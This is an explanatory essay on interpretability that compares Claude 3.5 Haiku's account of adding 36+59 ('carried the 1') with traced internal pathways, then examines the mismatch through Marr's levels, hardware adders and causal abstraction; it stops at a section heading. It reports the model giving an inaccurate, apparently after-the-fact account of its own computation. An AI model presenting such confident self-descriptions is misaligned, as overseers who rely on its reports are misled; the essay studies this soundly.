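# Levels of description and when a model's account of its own computation is wrong

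## What did the model say about its addition, and what was found inside it?

Language models are programs that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. When asked how it reached an answer, a model will usually write a fluent reply. That reply is the model's *account* of its own computation, or its self-description. Researchers can also look inside the model for evidence of how it produced the answer, and sometimes what they find does not match the account. The account may still be true, because one system can have several true descriptions at once. A pocket calculator, for example, both multiplies numbers and switches transistors on and off.

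Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. Then they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Claude replied: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". It gave the sum of the tens as 3+5+1=9, for a total of 95.

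All of that is correct arithmetic, and many people would explain the sum that way. But when the researchers traced how Claude had produced 95, they found that it had roughly estimated the total and, in parallel, looked up the last digit.

### The school method

What Claude described is the *carry algorithm*, the method that children learn for adding on paper. For two-digit numbers it goes like this:

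1. Add the ones digits. Here 6+9=15.
2. If the result is 10 or more, write down its last digit and carry a 1. Otherwise write the result down and carry nothing. Here the 5 goes down and the carry is 1.
3. Add the two tens digits and the carry. Here 3+5+1=9, so the answer is 95.

Let the first number have tens digit a₁ and ones digit a₀, and the second b₁ and b₀. The carry c equals 1 if a₀+b₀ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The ones digit of the answer is a₀+b₀−10c, and the part in front of it is a₁+b₁+c. Without the carry, the sum comes out as 85.

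*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses the term *algorithmic state* for the known intermediate variables of an algorithm, such as c. Claude's account is fairly specific if taken as a description of what happened inside the model. It implies that something between the question and the 95 serves as c, and that the tens digit depends on it.

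### How a model produces one answer

Claude is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Each new token takes one *forward pass*, a single calculation that predicts the next token from the input.

The calculation goes through a stack of *layers*. The network keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, at every token position, and each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. A layer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information from one token position to another. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) then works on the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. When the prompt ends in "36+59=", the model makes its prediction at the equals sign, so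 attention has to bring information about both numbers to that position before any MLP there can combine them.

Under the school method, a person would write a 5, note down a 1 and then write a 9. Claude instead produced 95 as a single token. The instruction to answer in one word left no room for written working, so any carrying had to happen inside the layers during one forward pass.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions or learned units in a network that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this number ends in 6". The features in the addition study come from a *replacement model*, a model that the researchers trained to imitate parts of Claude and that is easier to interpret. They used these features to draw an *attribution graph*, a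 diagram of which features contributed to one output and through which other features.

To work out what each addition feature does, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the companion methods paper *Circuit Tracing*, ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted that activity on a square, with one number along each side. A feature that tracks the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie along a diagonal, and a feature that tracks last digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

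Few other topics allow such a complete check, and the researchers needed it. Working only from samples of ordinary text, they had thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two are easy to confuse because 6+9 ends in 5. But 7+8 also ends in 5, and only a feature for "the sum ends in 5" should respond to it.

### An estimate and a last digit

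In the graph for 36+59, the earliest relevant features represent each number itself, its last digit and its rough size. The computation then splits. Lindsey and colleagues describe one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit, with the following features.

| Stage | Size pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Number to add | something near 57 | something ending in 9 |
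| Lookup | near 36 plus near 60 | ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Property of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The two results then combine to give 95. In this *parallel-pathway mechanism*, the network estimates the size of a sum and finds its last digit separately, then puts the two together. Ameisen and colleagues' fuller description includes a third pathway of medium precision, which the shorter description treats as part of the estimate.

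The figures in the size column are approximate, so they do not add up exactly. 36 plus 60 is 96, but the next feature is labelled "near 92". The researchers assigned each label by hand to mark the rough centre of the band of numbers to which the feature responds. The network does not hold the number 92 the way a person doing mental arithmetic might.

The lookup row is the one a schoolchild would most easily recognise, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to the memorised addition table for one-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the network needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature took the two numbers directly as input and was active whenever they summed to 5. It would be active for 1+4 and 2+3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1+3 and 2+4. These pairs contain the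 same four contributions, so their two totals add up to the same amount as the original two. If both original totals are above the threshold, at least one of the new ones must be too, and the feature would wrongly be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A general "the sum is 5" feature is therefore impossible in one step. The network needs another step between copying the two numbers to the equals sign and registering a property of their sum, and in Claude the lookup features provide that step.

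A rough estimate can lead to an exact answer if the last digit is known, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If the last digit is 5, the candidates include 85, 95 and 105. An estimate of 92 is closest to 95, so the answer is 95.

An estimate that is off by less than 5, together with the correct last digit, determines the sum. Any other whole number with that last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, so it is more than 5 away from the estimate, and the true sum is closer. For 36+59, where the last digit is 5, any estimate above 90 and below 100 gives 95. An estimate of exactly 90 is equally close to 85 and 95, and an estimate of 88 gives the wrong answer, 85.

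The tens digits alone don't give a precise enough estimate of 36+59. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can come to anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The size pathway therefore has to represent that 59 is nearly 60 and that 36 is well above 30. In the school method, adding the carried 1 to the tens gives 95 instead of 85. In the parallel-pathway mechanism, the estimate distinguishes 95 from 85, and no step has to check whether 6+9 reaches 10.

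The nearest-candidate rule simplifies what the network does, which needn't involve measuring distances from 92. Features for the size of the sum raise the scores of a band of possible answers, and the last-digit features raise the scores of answers ending in 5. Both raise the score of 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost none of the addition features represent the full solution until the very last layers. They describe "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", a heuristic being a rule of thumb that narrows down the answer without settling it. Their findings broadly agree with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues also showed which heuristics feed into which, which was new.

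Together, these rules of thumb are reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 100% of the two-digit sums right. A smaller research model with 18 layers had similar but less precise families of features, and scored 98.6%. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this imprecision may explain the difference, as one would expect if the answer depends on a close enough estimate.

The mechanism also operates in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" lookup feature active in tables of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end. It was also active in academic citations. For example, predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* amounts to adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of addition features in Claude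 itself, the effects were largely consistent with the graph.

### The same features in the conversation

So far the evidence concerns the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", but Claude gave its account in a conversation, where it could in principle add differently. To check, Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the longer prompt, which includes the request for an explanation, and worked backwards from the token 95. They found the same input, lookup and sum features.

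A transformer's calculation at one position can use only that position and earlier ones. The question "how did you get that?" came after Claude's answer of 95, so it cannot have changed how Claude arrived at that answer.

The graph shows how Claude produced the 95, though, not how it produced the explanation that followed. Claude wrote that explanation token by token, in later forward passes, with 36, 59 and 95 already in the text. In it, Claude wrote a 15, mentioned a carried 1 and added it to the tens, so one could fairly say that it worked through the school method in the explanation. But the researchers had asked how it got the answer it had already given, and it had written no working before giving that answer.

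### Why the account and the mechanism might differ

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to explain its addition because they were curious whether it could describe its own heuristics. They concluded "Apparently not!" and called the case a simple instance of a capability without "metacognitive" insight, meaning insight into the model's own thinking. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says a little more cautiously that Claude "seems to be unaware" of the strategies it learned.

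Their explanation is that Claude learned to explain sums and to do them through different processes. Its training text contains many explanations of addition in which people describe carrying, so in learning to continue such text, Claude learned to produce the same kind of explanation. It learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's internal settings to reduce its errors, favours any method that gets the number right, even one that no person has ever described. Nothing in either process obviously forces Claude's explanation to match the method it uses.

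This seems plausible, but it is an inference from how training works in general, and Anthropic's summary says only that the mismatch "may reflect" such a difference. If Claude describes carrying because people do, it would probably have described carrying whatever its circuits were doing. Even if it had carried, its account would have been right more or less by luck. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a later Anthropic study, presents evidence that models can report only a small part of their internal processing, which may be another reason the reply didn't mention the pathways.

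### Three questions in one

"Claude was wrong about how it added" sounds like a single claim, but it runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Part of Claude's account comes close to describing the mechanism. Claude mentioned adding 6 and 9, and the graph contains a lookup for numbers ending in 6 and 9. But that lookup gives "ends in 5", not 15, so it supplies no 1 to carry. The graph also has no evident counterpart to adding 3, 5 and 1. If the account is a list of internal steps, then on this evidence most of those steps are missing from the network.

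Whether Claude's account is a list of internal steps depends on its level of description, meaning how much detail it keeps and what kind of thing it describes. Someone who says "I carried the 1" is not talking about neurons. Claude's words may describe the sum in a way that could still be true with different circuitry, or they may only show why 95 is correct. A mismatch with the attribution graph counts against the account only if both describe the same thing.

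It is still uncertain whether this picture of the mechanism is right. Dalton, surveying the evidence for explicit algorithms inside large language models, calls the results of Lindsey and colleagues suggestive but not definitive. In Dalton's own experiments on Olmo-3-7B, an open model, simple classifiers could read the carry from the network's internal activity, but changing that activity did not reliably change the answers as a different carry should. So finding a carry inside a model is not enough to show that the model uses it, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent if the method can miss things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated a different case study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They used the original neurons of Llama 3.1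 8B, a model from Meta, and got analogous results. This makes it less likely that the intermediate steps in such graphs exist only in replacement models, but it does not confirm the graph for 36+59, because the task was not addition.

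## At which level of description is "I carried the 1" a claim?

A defender of Claude's account of 36+59 can point out that one system has true descriptions at several levels. The usual scheme for sorting them comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information in *Vision* (1982). He introduces the levels with a machine that adds, a supermarket cash register.

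### Marr's cash register

The *computational level* covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and this is true whatever numerals it uses and whatever is inside it. It adds instead of multiplying because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr says that these rules define addition. (Strictly, adding hours on a clock face obeys them too, but they do rule out multiplication.)

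The *algorithmic level* covers how the machine does the computation, including a representation, such as Arabic or binary numerals, and a procedure for getting from the inputs to the output. The *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr notes that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, implemented in a brain instead of wires and transistors.

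Carrying belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. His example of an algorithm for the cash register is "adding the least significant digits first and 'carrying' if the sum exceeds 9". Claude's account describes the same procedure with the numbers filled in.

In Marr's classification, "I carried the 1" is an algorithmic-level claim, because carrying is one of several ways to add. "I added 36 and 59" would be a true computational-level account, but Claude can't be defended by treating the two statements as equivalent. If a cash register used some other method, a manual that described carrying would be wrong even if every total was correct.

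A more careful version of the defence is that any correct method has to let the ones digits affect the tens. Baas observes in *Faster Carry-Propagate Adders*, a set of lecture notes on circuit design, that in computer hardware too, every digit of the output depends on the lowest digits of the input. Perhaps "I carried the 1" means only that the 6 and the 9 made the tens digit 9 instead of 8. In that sense Claude did carry, but so did everyone who got 95 for this sum by any method, so the sentence gives no information about how Claude did it.

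The representation also matters, because the choice of algorithm often depends on it. Arabic numerals make it explicit that 37 is three tens and seven ones. Roman numerals don't, which is why they are awkward to add. Marr observed that pocket calculators mostly worked directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers converted numbers to binary first. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. Only the leftmost column has a 1 in both numbers, so a computer adding them carries nothing until it reaches that last column. The report "I carried a 1" would be correct, but "6+9=15, so I carried the 1" would be wrong, because the computer never added 6 and 9. Claude's account is of the second, more specific kind.

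### Coarser and finer algorithms

The algorithmic level includes descriptions at different levels of detail. "Add the ones digits" is one step of the school method, but one child might do it by counting up nine from six, and another by remembering that 6 + 9 is 15. Counting and remembering are different algorithms for that step. "Add the ones, carry, add the tens" is a coarser description that is true of both children.

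Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four levels, with a level of "mechanisms" such as adders and multipliers between the algorithm and the hardware. He had dropped that level by the time of *Vision*, even though the machines he was describing had not changed, so the number of levels seems to be partly a matter of convenience.

This gives Claude's account a better defence. The account is true of a network if the network's many small operations fall into groups that each do the job of one step in the school method. The network needn't contain a written 15 or perform exactly three steps. Coarsening can merge steps and leave out detail, but it can't add a step that has no counterpart at the lower level, so if the coarse algorithm has a carry, something in the network must perform it.

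Computer hardware has clear examples on both sides of that line. Real adders mostly work in binary, but the decimal sum 347 + 256 = 603 shows the idea just as well.

A *ripple-carry adder* adds much as a child does. To add 347 and 256, it adds 7 and 6 to get 13 and carries 1, adds 4, 5 and 1 to get 10 and carries 1 again, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6. Long sums are slow because it can't finish a column until it has the carry from the column on its right. According to the University of Washington's *12 Adders*, a lecture on circuit design, adding two 16-digit binary numbers this way takes about 32 gate delays, where a gate delay is the time one logic gate takes to respond.

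A *carry-lookahead adder* avoids the wait by working out all the carries in parallel, directly from the input digits. It checks each column for two properties:

- The column *generates* a carry if its own two digits are enough to produce one. In decimal they must add up to 10 or more. In binary both must be 1.
- The column *propagates* a carry if it would pass on one that came in from the right. In decimal its digits must add up to exactly 9. In binary exactly one of them must be 1.

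Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let Gᵢ mean that column i generates a carry, Pᵢ that it propagates one, and Cᵢ that a carry enters column i. If nothing enters the rightmost column, the equations in a later version of the University of Washington lecture reduce to these:

C₁ = G₀

C₂ = G₁ or (P₁ and G₀)

C₃ = G₂ or (P₂ and G₁) or (P₂ and P₁ and G₀)

No carry appears on the right-hand side, so the circuit can compute each carry without first computing another. In 347+256, the ones column generates a carry (7+6=13) and the tens column propagates it (4+5=9), so C₂ is true and the hundreds digit goes up from 5 to 6. The circuit needs more complicated logic, but a 16-digit sum takes only about 8 gate delays.

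The ripple-carry and carry-lookahead adders have different circuits and work in a different order, but both contain a signal that is on exactly when a column receives a carry, and use it to compute that column's digit. "It carries" is therefore a true higher-level description of both, while "It waits for each carry before it finishes the next column" is true only of the ripple-carry adder.

In an intermediate design, the *carry-select adder*, one of these two claims can be true and the other false even for a two-digit sum. The adder splits the numbers into blocks and adds each higher block twice, once as if a carry were coming in and once as if it weren't. Baas sums this up as "speculatively add and select later". A decimal version given 36+59 would work out both 3+5=8 and 3+5+1=9 while it was still adding 6 and 9, then pick the 9 when the carry arrived. Applied to this adder, Claude's account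 of its own addition would be right that a carried 1 decided the tens digit but wrong that the ones were added before the tens.

A *residue number system* does without the carry altogether. It stores a number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers that share no common factor. With 10 and 11 as the fixed numbers, 36 becomes (6, 3), because 36 leaves 6 when divided by 10 and 3 when divided by 11. In the same way, 59 becomes (9, 4). The machine adds each pair of remainders separately and throws away any whole tens or elevens:

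- For 10: 6+9=15, which leaves 5.
- For 11: 3+4=7.

The result is (5, 7), and the only number from 0 to 109 with those remainders is 95. GlobalSpec's summary of the textbook *Computer Arithmetic Algorithms, Second Edition* describes additions in such a system as "inherently carry-free". The machine can add numbers of any length in one step, since no remainder depends on another. But it is slow to determine which of two numbers is larger, because a remainder on its own gives little idea of a number's size.

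"It carries" is false of the residue adder. A circuit that adds 3 and 4 may well use small binary carries of its own, but the adder never passes the ten in 6+9=15 to the other remainder, and no coarser description of the adder changes that.

Half of Claude's mechanism looks rather like a residue adder. A number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, and the last-digit pathway doesn't pass a ten to anything else. But Claude has a rough estimate of the sum's size instead of a second remainder, and size is hard to judge from residues. The mechanism also looks a little like a carry-select adder, since it ends by choosing between candidates such as 85 and 95, but it uses the estimate to choose rather than a carry.

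If the attribution graph is right, the carrying account looks false of Claude in the same way that it is false of the residue adder. This is uncertain because the ones digits must somehow affect the size pathway's estimate, and the graph's labels don't rule out that something in that pathway behaves like a carry.

### Same answers and same method

Two adders that always give the right answer can't be told apart by their answers alone. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm. Claude is weakly equivalent to a careful schoolchild on two-digit sums, since it got all of them right. Its account, read as a list of steps, is a claim of strong equivalence.

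Judging whether two algorithms are the same requires deciding which operations count as single steps. Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, called this the problem of the "level of aggregation" and quoted a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. If the steps are too big, the description is true but superficial, because the important processing may happen inside one of them. If they are too small, each step seems arbitrary, because its purpose depends on a larger plan. Pylyshyn proposed looking for a system's *functional architecture*, the basic operations that it performs without any further steps of the kind that the theory is about.

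He accepted that one "can and should" describe behaviour at a variety of levels, but he wanted at least a sketch of how a mechanism could produce the regularities described. Without that, he thought, an account describes a phenomenon but doesn't explain it. By this standard, a reading of "I carried the 1" that fits any correct adder would describe the addition without explaining it.

Pylyshyn discussed several kinds of evidence for strong equivalence, and they carry over to language models unevenly.

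One kind is evidence of intermediate states, which psychologists often get by asking people to think aloud. Pylyshyn distinguished people's answers, which a theory should be able to reproduce, from their remarks about how they got them, which a researcher may choose whether to believe. Claude's 95 is an answer, and its account is a remark. He warned that such remarks may include "retrospective rationalizations", and that people often leave steps out, so a step missing from a report may still have happened. The warning about rationalization is quite relevant to Claude, which gave its account only after it had answered.

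Errors can also be evidence of which algorithm a system uses. Pylyshyn described work by Brown, Burton and others that used a large number of very detailed rules to account systematically for children's subtraction mistakes, which can look random. Marr made a similar point about vision, that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36+59, which is ten too low, and will make this error only on sums that need a carry. A system with a poor estimate and a correct last digit could also answer 85, but it could just as well answer 105, and it could get 32+43 wrong even though that sum needs no carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku made no errors on two-digit sums, so this test can't be used there. The errors of the smaller 18-layer model would be more informative.

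Pylyshyn put more weight on how the effort of a computation varies with its input. Some computers can fetch an entry from a table directly, in about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that stores everything on one long tape, can imitate this and give the same answers, but the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Algorithms whose effort varies with input in the same way are *complexity equivalent*, which Pylyshyn considered necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. In people, the usual measure of effort is reaction time. This kind of evidence is close to useless for a one-token answer from a transformer, because the calculation goes through the same layers whether or not the sum needs a carry.

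His other main criterion was *cognitive penetrability*. If an operation changes in a sensible way when a person's beliefs or goals change, it can't be part of the fixed architecture. Most adults can add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 if asked, so two-digit addition is presumably not a basic operation for them. One could test a model similarly by telling it to use a particular method, while still answering in one token, and checking whether the pathways change.

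*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a reply to this programme, argues that evidence such as processing times and verbal reports can't decide between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. On this view, psychologists have to study the procedure and the brain together. That was a demanding condition for research on people, but it is more practical for language models, whose internal activity researchers can record and change. It also sets a stricter standard for Claude's account, because "the carry is 1" would have to correspond to a recognisable kind of internal state that recurs across many sums, rather than happen to match a different state in each one.

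### Where the levels divide in a neural network

People disagree about which of Marr's levels the attribution graph describes, though all accept that it describes something inside the network. The level affects whether the graph can contradict an account given at the algorithmic level.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, treat the levels as different questions about one mechanism, not as larger and smaller parts of it. The implementation level identifies the parts and what each one does. The algorithmic level describes how the parts are organised, especially any pattern that would give the same result with other parts. In one of their examples, from cell biology, two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch, and the explanation doesn't depend on what the components are made of.

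Carrying is a pattern of this kind, in which the overflow from one column feeds into the next. The graph for 36+59 shows a different pattern, in which the model works out the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel, then combines them. The individual features in the graph may belong to the implementation level, but a description of how they are arranged is a claim about organisation, so on Bechtel and Shagrir's view it competes directly with Claude's account.

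Bechtel and Shagrir were arguing against people who think implementation details are explanation enough. If those people are right, carrying has no level of its own, and Claude's account can only be a loose summary of what the parts do. Bechtel and Shagrir also mention Piccinini and Craver's view that higher-level descriptions are incomplete sketches of a mechanism, to be filled in later. This allows a more charitable reading of Claude's account, but if the sketch includes a carry, some part of the mechanism still has to correspond to it, and the graph has no obvious candidate.

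*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token. This makes even "it adds" a less certain claim about a language model than about a cash register. The paper cites work by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Counting was a poor description of what GPT-4 was doing. The claim that Claude adds also needs evidence, and a perfect score on two-digit sums is good evidence for it over that range.

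Ku and colleagues place methods borrowed from psychology, such as error analysis, at the algorithmic level. They place circuits at the implementation level, along with two tools for studying them. Activation patching replaces the activity at one place in a network to see what changes, and sparse autoencoders pick out features. This division seems to offer a defense of Claude's account. If the graph describes the implementation and the account describes the algorithm, perhaps the two are compatible, just as "it multiplies" and "it switches transistors" are both true of a calculator.

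Findings about implementation can still count against a claim about the algorithm, because two descriptions at different levels are compatible only if the lower one could implement the higher one. For example, the parts of a residue adder are at the implementation level, and they are good evidence that it doesn't carry. Ku and colleagues also say that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and they include "distributed, multi-part algorithms" in the findings they list under implementation.

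One could equally reserve the implementation level for chips and memory, because the same trained network can run on different chips, much as the same algorithm can run in a child and in a cash register. Features and circuits would then belong to the algorithmic level, and the graph and Claude's account would be competing descriptions at that level. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to these models, and says that dividing the levels "tends to be a choice that needs to be argued for".

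Whether circuits count as implementation or as a fine-grained algorithm matters little for the carrying account. In the first case, the question is whether they implement the carry algorithm, and in the second, whether the fine-grained algorithm can be coarsened into it. Both answers depend on whether something in the network serves as the carry, and whether changing its value changes the tens digit accordingly. Finding out takes experiments on the network's internal values and a rule for deciding which of those values would count as the carry.

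## When does a network implement an algorithm?

The theory of *causal abstraction* gives an exact condition for calling an algorithm a higher-level description of a network. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to something inside the network, and changing that part of the network must have the effect the algorithm predicts. For Claude's account to meet this condition, some internal value must correspond to the carried 1. If an experimenter switched that value off during 36+59, the answer should drop to 85.

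### Running and translating

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin by treating both the algorithm and the system as *causal models*. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. In the school method, the carry c is a variable whose parents are the two ones digits and whose mechanism is the rule for when to carry. A neural network is also a causal model in this sense. Each neuron's activity is a variable, and the network's weights determine the mechanisms. To run a causal model, we set the inputs and work forward until every variable has a value.

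An *intervention* changes a mechanism. The simplest kind holds a variable at a fixed value, whatever the values of its parents. Holding the carry c at 0 during 36+59 changes the tens digit from 9 to 8 but leaves the last digit at 5. Systems that give the same answers can react differently to interventions, so interventions are a better test of a system's method than its answers alone.

Suppose L is a detailed, low-level causal model and H is a simpler, high-level one. Comparing them takes two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H. The other, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if this equation holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

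τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

In words, running and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running.

Suppose a decimal ripple-carry adder, which passes a carry from each column to the next, is adding 36 and 59, and we hold the wire between the two columns off. If we let the circuit run and then translate its final state into digits, we get 85. If we translate first, holding the wire off corresponds to setting the carry c to 0 in the school method, which then also gives 85. For the circuit to implement the school method, the two routes must agree for every sum and every intervention that has a translation. The residue adder, which stores only remainders, gives the same answers as the school method when nobody interferes with it. But it has no signal that stands for the carry across all sums, so no intervention on it translates to setting c to 0.

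*Constructive abstraction* is stricter than this definition because it ties each high-level variable to a particular part of the system. Each variable of H has its own group of variables in L, and the groups don't overlap. A rule for each group specifies which high-level value each state of the group stands for. The abstraction ignores any variables in L that belong to no group.

A small network that checks whether two numbers are equal shows why a high-level variable sometimes has to be matched to a group of units. The network has two units, with activities max(0, x₁−x₂) and max(0, x₂−x₁). Both are 0 when the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so the pair represents the high-level variable "same or different". Neither unit can represent it alone, because the first is also 0 when x₂ is larger and the second is also 0 when x₁ is larger.

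*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such matching breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. The carry, for example, merges the possible sums of two ones digits into two values, one for 0 to 9 and one for 10 to 18. None of the three operations creates a new variable, which is the formal reason coarsening can't add a step.

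In trained networks, the variables of interest are rarely stored in separate groups of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two inputs, but on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so overwriting one neuron disturbs both inputs. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives each input its own axis, and an experimenter can then change each one separately.

For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a change of coordinates before the grouping. They say a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system under a suitable change of coordinates. They describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not find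 groups of neurons that stood for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but after rotating the activity of a layer, they found directions that did.

The *alignment map* specifies which parts or directions of a network stand for each variable of an algorithm. The word "suitable" in the definition matters because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make very different algorithms fit the same network.

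### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, and an arbitrary one may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. They mostly use *interchange interventions*, which replace an internal value while the network processes one input (the *base*) with the value it takes on another input (the *source*). Because the replacement comes from a real run, researchers can run the algorithm on the source to work out what the replacement should represent. If the source is 30+54, a value that stands for the carry should represent "no carry".

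*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating mechanisms inside language models, illustrates this with the base 17+25 and the source 30+47. The base has a carry, since 7+5=12, and the source doesn't. Running the school method on the base with the source's carry gives 1+2+0=3 for the tens digit and leaves the last digit at 2, so the answer changes from 42 to 32. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, but replaces the activity of the part thought to hold the carry with that part's activity on the source. If the network outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence that the part holds the carry.

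*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps whose result the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tested)

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Swaps between different inputs make the test more demanding.

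The test is much more informative when the two sums in a pair have opposite carries. Of the 100 possible combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two sums picked at random have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). For those pairs, swapping the carry should have no effect under the school method, so swapping an irrelevant part of the network would also pass the test. An IIA of 50% on random pairs could therefore mean that the experimenter had found nothing.

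To test an algorithm this way, one needs an alignment map, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS) is a method for learning one. It looks for a small set of directions in a layer's activity that behave as a chosen variable should. Let h be the activity on the base and h′ the activity on the source. Let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

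Rh is the base's activity along the k directions, and Rh′ is the source's. The formula replaces the first with the second and leaves activity at right angles to those directions unchanged. During training, DAS adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The network's weights don't change. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs not used for training.

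DAS searches for the alignment that best fits the algorithm, so a low IIA is evidence that the network doesn't implement it. This evidence is limited to the layers, positions and kinds of alignment that the search covered. The network could store the variable somewhere else, or in a way that no linear subspace captures.

### When an algorithm fits only some of the time

Exact transformation either holds or fails, and a trained network will almost always fail it somewhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define *approximate abstraction*, which comes in degrees. It requires a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a choice of how often to test each intervention, and a way of summarising the results in one number. IIA is the version that scores each pair of outcomes as the same or different and takes the average. Other researchers use the largest discrepancy instead, because an average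 can hide a single bad failure among many successes.

Because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, it can be hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an IIA of 70% would mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading explanation that happens to predict many of the outputs.

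They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z) without errors. For each layer, they used DAS to test several hypotheses about what the network had computed so far: it still held the three numbers separately, it had added two of them, or it already had the total. Up to layer 4, the separate numbers fitted well. By layer 11, the network had only the total. In between, "X+Y first" fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y. But this hypothesis was still only partly accurate, as if the network had reached different stages on different inputs.

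Pîslar and colleagues' solution is to combine algorithms. A combined model might describe the network as adding X and Y first when X is 3 or less, adding Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and computing the total directly when X is larger. A computer search assigns inputs to whichever algorithm fits them to a required accuracy. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. It is always accurate because it specifies only that the network gets the right total.

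This exposes a trade-off between *faithfulness*, measured by IIA, and *strength*, the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm explains. An explanation that covers no inputs is always perfectly faithful. In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was 90% or higher, but had no advantage at 80%. In a second task on true-or-false logic with 64 possible inputs, some single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while a combination of them explained 75%.

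The same could be true of Claude. It might carry on some sums and estimate on others, in which case "I carried the 1" would be true of only some of its answers. Claude's account was about 36+59, so even a high average IIA for carrying across many sums wouldn't settle whether that account was true.

### Addition as two causal models

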